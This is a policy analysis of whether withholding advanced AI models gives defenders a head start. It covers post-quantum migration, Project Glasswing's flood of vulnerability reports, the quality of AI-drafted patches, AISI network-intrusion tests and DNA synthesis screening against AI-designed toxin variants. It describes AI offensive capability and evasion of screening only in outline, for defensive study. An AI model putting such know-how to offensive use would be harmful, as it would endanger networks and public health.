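About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, The Record). This is strong evidence that some defences mature before a threat is public. It would be conclusive if the new encryption also held up once attackers could break the old kind.

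One reason to switch encryption early is that waiting is already risky. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption can be broken. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and sets security rules for classified systems, says adversaries are doing this. Anyone whose messages must stay secret for 15 years therefore has a reason to switch before anyone can break the encryption. Most defences against AI misuse lack this incentive, because a hospital is not harmed today by being vulnerable to next year's hacking tool.

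The 70% figure also overstates how complete the migration is. A few large companies carry much of the internet's traffic, and they can switch millions of people by updating a browser or a server. A factory controller may need new hardware, but it handles almost no traffic and so barely affects the figure. The figure covers encryption but not digital signatures, which organisations have to replace separately.

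Official deadlines gave organisations years to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Britain wanted them to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, but set earlier deadlines for their most important systems, of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. He also notes that Google had set itself a 2029 target, and that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

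### A warning without the details

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration, in a notice reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

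Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models, partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

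Both companies moved the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner. They were unusually well placed to foresee what AI could do to cryptography, but had kept to the slower schedule despite a general warning and a published standard. Their own findings apparently led them to speed up.

Other organisations changed less. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also signed by Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, called for migration "as soon as possible" but set no date. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Martin reported that Britain had kept its timetable, although Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that the deadlines were optional. These responses are promises and advice from the first few days,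 and nobody yet knows how much faster migration will go.

The replacements were already available because people had been preparing for quantum computers. The same standards protect against the new weaknesses, which came from AI, because the standards rely on different mathematics. Preparing for one threat can therefore help against another that few people foresaw, though the protection may not last. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack has no practical use, and NIST remains confident in the standards, but Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

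Withholding the details made the warning harder to act on. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST named no affected algorithm and that people who knew more had to keep quiet. He fears a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

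Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems to migrate, of which 300 use the weakened method, and can migrate 50 a month. If it knows which method is affected, it can migrate all 300 in six months. If it doesn't know and picks systems at random, it will have migrated only about 90 of the 300 by then, leaving about 210 exposed.

The government could give some guidance without describing the attack, but the guidance could still contain clues. The NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It did not say that any of them had been broken. Soghoian recounts that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the secret discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Attackers can read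 the same list, but even if they learned which method was weak, they would still be far from knowing how to break it.

The secret may not last either, so the length of defenders' head start is unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that Simon was right about rediscovery if they found the same ones, but whether they did is not public.

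### Pressure without publicity

If publicity works mainly by putting pressure on organisations, a deadline might apply the same pressure with less danger. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* explains in theory why a deadline can make a software maker hurry. But people have to believe that something will happen when it passes. CERT/CC's deadline was believable because the centre did publish flaws. Britain's migration targets were less believable, and Whitehouse had to reject the excuse that quantum computers able to break encryption "may never turn up". The US rule on new equipment is stricter, since a supplier that has not switched should lose the sale, but it had not yet taken effect when the AI findings became public.

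An announced release date works as a deadline only if the developer keeps to it. A promise to wait until defenders are ready would remove the pressure to prepare, because organisations that did nothing would get more time. A developer might avoid this by setting a date and allowing an extension only for defenders who can show they have been working and need longer.

Showing defenders the threat privately can also prompt them to act. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their plans forward while the method was still secret. They announced the new date only after several days of public alarm, which may have influenced them, but they did not wait for attackers to have the capability. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, had a private briefing too. According to Tsai, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, then told people, "Do not ignore this", and advised them to assume that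 anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

This works best on organisations that can judge the evidence and act on it themselves. Others have to trust what those organisations tell them. Prince could tell people that the threat was urgent but could not show them the proof, while Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, was saying that people were reading too much into the warnings. With Firesheep, a sceptical manager could confirm the threat by trying the tool in a café. The testing service that Ee and co-authors proposed might be almost as convincing, but it could not reach hundreds of thousands of organisations in a few months.

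There is less evidence about the law. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) used public databases and software makers' websites to analyse how long the makers took to release patches, and found that they reacted faster when legislation put pressure on them. This fits Gans's theoretical result that liability makes a bank use its head start. But laws tend to cover the flaws that customers also fear most, such as those that expose private data, so the makers may have acted faster partly because they feared losing customers.

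None of these pressures helps an organisation that lacks the means to respond. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that critical infrastructure operators and others with few resources would find the migration hardest. By contrast, Whitehouse expects people whose devices update automatically to get the new encryption without doing anything, so for them only Apple, Google or Microsoft needs to respond.

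## Software: can flaws be fixed within the head start?

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a direct test of delaying a model's release so that others can prepare. Whether its nine-week head start was long enough depends on how quickly people can fix newly discovered flaws and install the fixes on affected computers.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model worked out how to forge certificates, which browsers rely on to tell a genuine website from a fake. An attacker could have used this to host a false bank site that looked perfectly real. Anthropic reported in May that the flaw had a patch. Getting any flaw to that point, and then protecting users, takes six steps:

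| Step | Who does the work | How AI affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Anyone with the code and a capable model | Much faster; several Glasswing partners found flaws at over ten times their earlier rate |
| Verify it | A security firm or the software's maintainers | A model can supply a test that triggers the flaw, but people still judge how serious it is |
| Report it | Whoever found it | AI writes reports quickly, so maintainers have more to read |
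| Write a patch | The maintainers | AI can draft one for a few dollars, but often gets it wrong |
| Test and release it | The maintainers | AI can run checks, but somebody who knows the code has to approve the change |
| Install it | Device makers, IT staff and users | Little; it depends on update systems and people's schedules |

Speeding up one step helps users only until a later step reaches its limit. Suppose a project can repair 10 flaws a month, and AI raises the number of valid reports from 5 a month to 50. Users get 10 repairs a month instead of 5, and the backlog grows by 40 reports a month.

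Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Organisations then take about nine weeks to install a patch, according to the industry average that Landolt and colleagues used, so the whole repair takes about 11 weeks even if verification takes no time. The two-week figure is probably too low, because Anthropic can only have calculated it from flaws that maintainers had already patched, while slower repairs were still under way. Fable 5's safeguards limited what attackers gained after nine weeks, but a typical repair would not have reached everyone by then.

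### Results after six weeks

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (the two most serious grades) in their software. Anthropic did not give the total number fixed. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

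Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Firefox 150 came out on 21 April, seven weeks before Fable 5. Mozilla needed access to Mythos Preview to make these repairs, but it finished them before the public had a model of this class, so the strong form of the exposure claim is false for at least these 271 flaws.

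Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic did the searching itself and sent its findings to the maintainers. It had scanned more than 1,000 projects by 22 May:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked, real and still rated serious | 1,094 |
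| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic said the patch count was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle such reports were already overloaded. It expected many more patches soon.

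Anthropic's comparison of open-source projects with its paying customers illustrates the overload. Companies using Claude Security, a tool built on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. This count and the open-source count cover different mixes of minor and serious flaws, so they don't measure speed precisely. Anthropic plausibly attributes the gap to the companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who first have to receive and understand someone else's report.

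In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic released no details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supports him. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic has since partly answered the complaint about secrecy by publishing details of flaws in widely used software such as OpenSSL, nginx and the Linux kernel.

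### The argument over 217 fixes

The sharpest criticism came in November from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity noted that Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings in open-source software by 2 November, and that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Since early September, findings had risen by almost 12,000 and the number marked fixed by 15.

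These numbers are accurate, but dividing one by the other is misleading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers cannot repair flaws they haven't been told about, and Anthropic (2026) had reported only 5,087 of the 37,966 candidates.

The 217 is also too low. Patrick Cornelißen, who runs the German site KIberblick, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a patch, whether or not they had replied to the report. The 217 are only those that also had the status "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of figures changes the result about twentyfold:

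| Findings on 2 November 2026 | Number | Share patched, counting 629 | Share patched, counting 217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

The claim that repairs had nearly stopped also depends on the ledger. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The dashboard count had risen by 208 in the two months when the ledger count rose by 15. Garrity took the mismatch as a sign that nobody was reviewing the data properly. That is a fair complaint about Anthropic's record-keeping, but the mismatch also makes the ledger a poor measure of repairs.

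Neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Cornelißen points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch these flaws without them appearing on Anthropic's dashboard. Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, which is the part that relies most on volunteers.

VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the findings was better supported. Anthropic reported that 94.2% of findings proved to be real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

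Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received a particularly poor batch of reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by November, 19 did not describe security flaws, six described minor ones, and nine were undecided. In May, after hours of checking, only one of five "confirmed" findings had turned out to be a flaw, and it was minor.

Garrity also argued that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic held on to them, but the evidence for this is weak. He cited the ledger's 1,654 duplicates in November, compared with two in September. Anthropic, however, uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own. Any flaws that somebody else had already reported would be among the 419 findings marked "withdrawn", along with those Anthropic dropped for other reasons. Garrity's discovery that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before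 Anthropic reported them is better evidence. It at least shows that Simon's reply to Rescorla, that different people tend to find the same bugs, still applies.

Even on the most favourable reading, maintainers fell further behind. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays dashboard figures showing that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported about 3,500 more and maintainers had patched another 532. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Many of the newer reports were unverified, so some of these flaws will turn out not to need a patch.

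Verification held up even more findings than patching did. Anthropic paid six outside firms to check the model's findings, and after months they had reached only a sixth of them. In response, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October, a service that lets maintainers request a scan of their project and receive the findings without waiting for an outside firm (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers get reports sooner, but they have to check the findings themselves.

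### A hundred developers and one

The developer of radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs, asked for such a scan. He writes as pancake and maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby, largely by himself. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that he received 372 reports in one email. Each included steps to reproduce the flaw, and he spotted no false alarms. The project's policy was to disclose and fix any known flaw within 24 hours.

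He asked his employer, the security company NowSecure, for a couple of weeks of paid time, and fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days with the help of several AI models. That pace is impressive for one person, and suggests that AI can relieve the shortage of maintainers as well as worsen it. But he had known the code for years and had the skill to build his own tools for tracking the reports. He also had a security company willing to pay him for unrelated work, while a volunteer with an ordinary day job would have had only evenings.

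According to pancake, Mozilla's 271 fixes took more than 100 developers about two months. The comparison shows how much effort an organisation can put into a head start when it has staff to move from other work, which radare2 did not. It doesn't show that pancake worked faster, because Mozilla was also developing its methods and finding many of the flaws itself.

As pancake repaired the reported flaws, he also found more. Following up one report could uncover another four bugs, and his 372 reports eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. A maintainer who plans a head start around the first batch of reports may therefore badly underestimate the work.

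*The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) argues that even good reports can overwhelm volunteer maintainers. Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop environment GNOME, says that AI-written reports were mostly worthless for much of 2025 but are now mostly good. Attaching a fix to a report saves maintainers less work than one might think, because someone has to review the fix. Some GNOME maintainers have banned AI-generated reports. Catanzaro opposes the bans because nearly all reports of security flaws now come from AI and attackers will find the flaws anyway. In October, curl took a milder step and began accepting low- and medium-severity reports only in public, which reduces the private handling they need.

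Commercial software makers were also struggling. In June, companies' security-response teams and open-source projects were telling VulnCheck that the volume of reports was overwhelming them.

### Patches written by AI

If people are the limit, an obvious remedy is to have AI write the patches too. 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested how well this works on six real flaws in software including Chrome and the Linux kernel (*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 2026). The researchers picked serious flaws whose official fixes changed several parts of the code (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full paper). All six became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have seen the fixes in training.

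The researchers gave each flaw to two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, under three sets of working conditions and with nine different prompts. Some prompts contained correct advice about the repair and others contained mistakes, as a hurried colleague's might. With 20 attempts at each combination, this produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official repair. The remaining 6,080 came out as follows, with some of the detail from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*:

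| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.4% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

Correct advice raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, while wrong advice cut it to 15%. Many apparent successes were also fragile. For one flaw, the models often neutralised certain characters in a user's input instead of properly repairing the flaw by replacing the component that ran the input as code. An attacker might get past such a patch by writing the input differently.

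Each attempt cost two to three dollars, so a maintainer could ask for several. If each had an independent 26% chance of being clean, four attempts would produce at least one clean patch 70% of the time, for about $10. But the attempts are not really independent, because success varied widely from flaw to flaw, and the maintainer would still have to work out which patch was clean. Cheap patches therefore save less expert time than one would expect from their price.

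These rates probably understate what AI can do for ordinary flaws, since the researchers chose difficult ones and left the models on default settings with cost limits. 1Password later acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have held the models back. The two models also graded the patches, with people reviewing cases where the models disagreed, so some grades may be wrong. Anthropic advised the researchers to test patches by running the software instead of having a model read the code, and to keep an expert as the final reviewer.

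Pancake's experience a few months later was similar, even with better models. Anthropic attached suggested patches to its reports, but he often had to rework them because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left the same mistake in nearby code. He got through 200 flaws quickly by using AI to draft and investigate while he reviewed the results himself.

### How far attackers' tools moved in eight months

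Repairs made during a head start protect less if the next model finds flaws that the last one missed. For example, radare2's maintainer, Pancake, had early access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme and had already fixed every flaw it found when Anthropic's scan found 372 more. The earlier fixes would have prepared radare2 well for an attacker whose model was only as good as the first.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the threat more directly, by telling models to break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a network called The Last Ones, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI reported that a version tested in May did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment. The Decoder's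 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level.

Both networks were small and had nobody defending them, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy. The work took five months, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed.

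| Published | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
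| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to get through AISI's test network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model's fastest run cost about $50, and that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The models had only a goal and a starting point. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier networks.

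*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out AISI's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Automated software protected the computers, but no security staff watched for intruders. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked any patches issued from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip a stage of the attack. The network was small, with no real employees and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

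Some of these conditions made the test easier than a real attack, though the lack of old equipment and careless users may have made it harder. The improvement is easier to trust than the absolute result, because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same network and failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another company, Irregular, also found an improvement in tests on real software and hardware. Success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

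A company that began strengthening its network in April, using The Last Ones to gauge the danger, would have faced a far more capable attacker by December. Patches and good practices, such as limiting who can administer a system, remain useful, but the company would have needed to keep preparing. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the unrelenting progress of the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

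### Attacks in the real world

So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 added in 2026 by early November. It knew of attacks using only two of the 442. One of those two flaws, in the publishing platform Ghost, let a stranger read a site's database without logging in.

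The low number of attacks is good news, but it fits two explanations about equally well. The danger may have been exaggerated, as VulnCheck concluded, or Glasswing may have worked, with defenders repairing the flaws before attackers found them. The count also leaves out the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet published, and nobody can check whether attackers are using those.

British officials saw a similar pattern at first. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 flaws in October, and that in early November experts still had not seen a matching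 rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The best-known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

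The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks was new, and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI agents searched more thoroughly and more cheaply than people, so they quickly found forgotten passwords and unprotected connections that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Glasswing could have met all its patching targets without stopping these attacks. The victims needed to correct their own settings, which they could have done at any time without access to Mythos.

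### Would more time have helped?

From late May to early November, maintainers patched a little under 100 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software each month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the reports still open on 2 November, even if no more arrived. The true figure is lower, because some reports are wrong and some flaws are trivial, but it is still far longer than any delay that a developer has considered. The maintainers were therefore short of staff rather than time, and doubling the number of people who can check and repair flaws would help more than doubling a nine-week head start.

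Smaller projects had trouble getting access. Radare2 could not request a scan until October, four months after Fable 5's release. Anthropic could have offered the service earlier, but reports like pancake's would have reached other maintainers who had no employer to give them two weeks for the work.

Lack of motivation was seldom the main obstacle for software makers. The GNOME maintainers who ban AI reports come closest to refusing to prepare, although overwork is part of their reason. Motivation may matter more among the organisations attacked in the autumn, which had years of official advice about the weaknesses involved. Presumably some ignored the advice and others lacked the staff to follow it, but the NCSC's account does not distinguish between them.

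Two groups of defenders needed more time. Organisations that install updates by hand could not have finished within nine weeks, even if every patch had been ready promptly. Nobody could have rebuilt a large network between April and December at the pace AISI's tests would have required. Longer delays would help both groups, provided attackers could not obtain an equivalent model in the meantime.

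An AI developer can supply money more easily than time, but most of what Anthropic committed to Glasswing was credits for using its model. Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting fixes, but not for a maintainer's wages.

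## DNA synthesis screening: a defence built in advance but unevenly adopted

Volunteer maintainers fell behind on Glasswing's reports partly because so many flaws needed separate repairs. Companies that make DNA to order can share screening software, so one update can protect many of them. In 2023, Microsoft and some of these companies began fixing a weakness in that software before the public knew about it. Governments have taken much longer to require companies to screen orders.

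### What DNA companies check

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and crops, but somebody could also use it to produce a toxin or a virus. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks made by companies that screen orders: they compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. A match doesn't necessarily end the order, because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

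Screening applies regardless of which AI model, if any, a customer used. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it. She said cybersecurity has no equally clear checkpoint.

The tools are good at recognising known threats. NIST sent their developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones.

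AI makes screening harder because it can design new proteins, and some toxins are proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and their order largely determines the protein's shape and therefore what it does. A typical chain of 300 amino acids could be arranged in about 10³⁹⁰ ways, too many to list in a database, so screening has relied on dangerous sequences resembling known ones, which they usually do. But AI tools can propose a new chain that should fold into a chosen shape, so a protein might act like a known toxin without having a closely similar sequence.

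### A weakness repaired before publication

In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used open-source tools to generate designs for thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin, but nobody made the proteins. Two large synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the sequences through their screening software, which missed them.

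A White House biosecurity official called this the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Microsoft and its partners handled it much like a software flaw, telling a few trusted people and withholding publication while they worked on a fix.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft found the weakness |
| One or two weeks later | The major screening tools had a first patch |
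| About July 2024 | The team told synthesis companies worldwide and pointed them to the updated software |
| December 2024 | The team published a preliminary paper without the most sensitive details |
| October 2025 | The full study appeared in the journal *Science* |

The first patch might have worked only on ricin, so Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested the screening tools on many more proteins. They generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins, then used computer predictions of each version's shape to judge which were most likely to work like the original.

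The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported, but missed many of the altered ones. Before the repair, one tool flagged only about 23% of the altered versions, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the repair, the tools flagged 72% on average. For the versions judged most likely to work, the average was 97%, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

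The 97% figure matters more, because a protein that doesn't work is no use to an attacker. But the average tool still missed about 3 in every 100 of the versions most likely to work. Nobody knows how many of those would have been toxic, because the researchers had only predictions.

This is probably the best test so far of the strong form of the exposure claim, that no defence matures before release. Screening companies repaired their tools without an attack, a public scandal or a legal order, so they evidently did not need publicity to act. But only the weakness was secret. The design tools were already open source, and a supporter of the exposure claim could say that open access to them allowed Microsoft to find the weakness.

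That reply shows only that Microsoft needed the tools, and private access would have been enough. A company with a new protein-design model could give private access by letting screening providers test their software on the model's designs before release. Alexanian wants a regular channel that AI developers can use, before they publish, to warn the people who need to respond.

### How long the repair will last

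Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues have since given four of the patched tools a harder test, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two performed well without changes, and newer versions of the other two performed better than before. The paper also cites laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggested that the protein design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the patched software.

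But the same researchers expect the defence to weaken. The present tools will become ineffective if AI can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, which current models seem largely unable to do. The long-term answer may be software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but as of July 2026 no such system was ready for use.

James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, would like the study repeated every six months. Its design tools were already two years old when it appeared in *Science*, and a fix that works against one model may not be enough against the next, as with software flaws.

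### Who can see the sensitive data

Wittmann told Microsoft Research that the team patched the tools within two weeks and expanded its paper within months, but then spent between a year and a half and two years working out how to release the information responsibly. Some experts told the team never to share such findings, while others insisted that nobody could build defences without them.

The team asked of each piece of data whether publishing it would help an attacker more than the tools that were already public. This allowed them to put back much of what they had left out of the preliminary paper. They sorted the rest into three tiers:

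- the altered sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the tools had flagged;
- the code that generated them.

IBBIS controls access. Researchers give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality, while rejected applicants are told why and can respond. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and that data can be made public if the risk subsides.

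Reviewers for *Science* had asked for some of the withheld details, but the journal accepted this arrangement instead. Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. The arrangement resembles defender-first access to a model, except that it includes no date for general access.

Publishing the paper was useful even after the repair. Alexanian said scientists who had already made commitments on responsible protein design found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. A private repair protects the companies that receive it but gives legislators and other companies little reason to do more.

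### A good tool that sellers need not use

Better screening software doesn't help if a DNA seller doesn't screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have committed to screening, had more than 40 members in 10 countries in 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* still described most screening as voluntary and unevenly applied.

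Cost is a major reason for the uneven adoption, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, which cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer is legitimate. The sum is small, but a company that skips the checks can still undercut one that makes them.

The gaps matter more than their number suggests, because a buyer whom one company turns away can try another. IFP, a Washington think tank, published *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* in June 2026. The strategy counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on the problem full-time. Writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) list the strategy's targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. The targets are for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to recognise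 dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for public information to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through.

### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The US government tried to improve screening coverage by attaching a condition to research funding. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under President Biden's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from companies that followed the framework. Parts of it were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

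By then President Trump had rescinded Biden's order. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, he signed an order giving the science office 90 days to revise or replace it. More than 400 days later, US Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether a new version existed.

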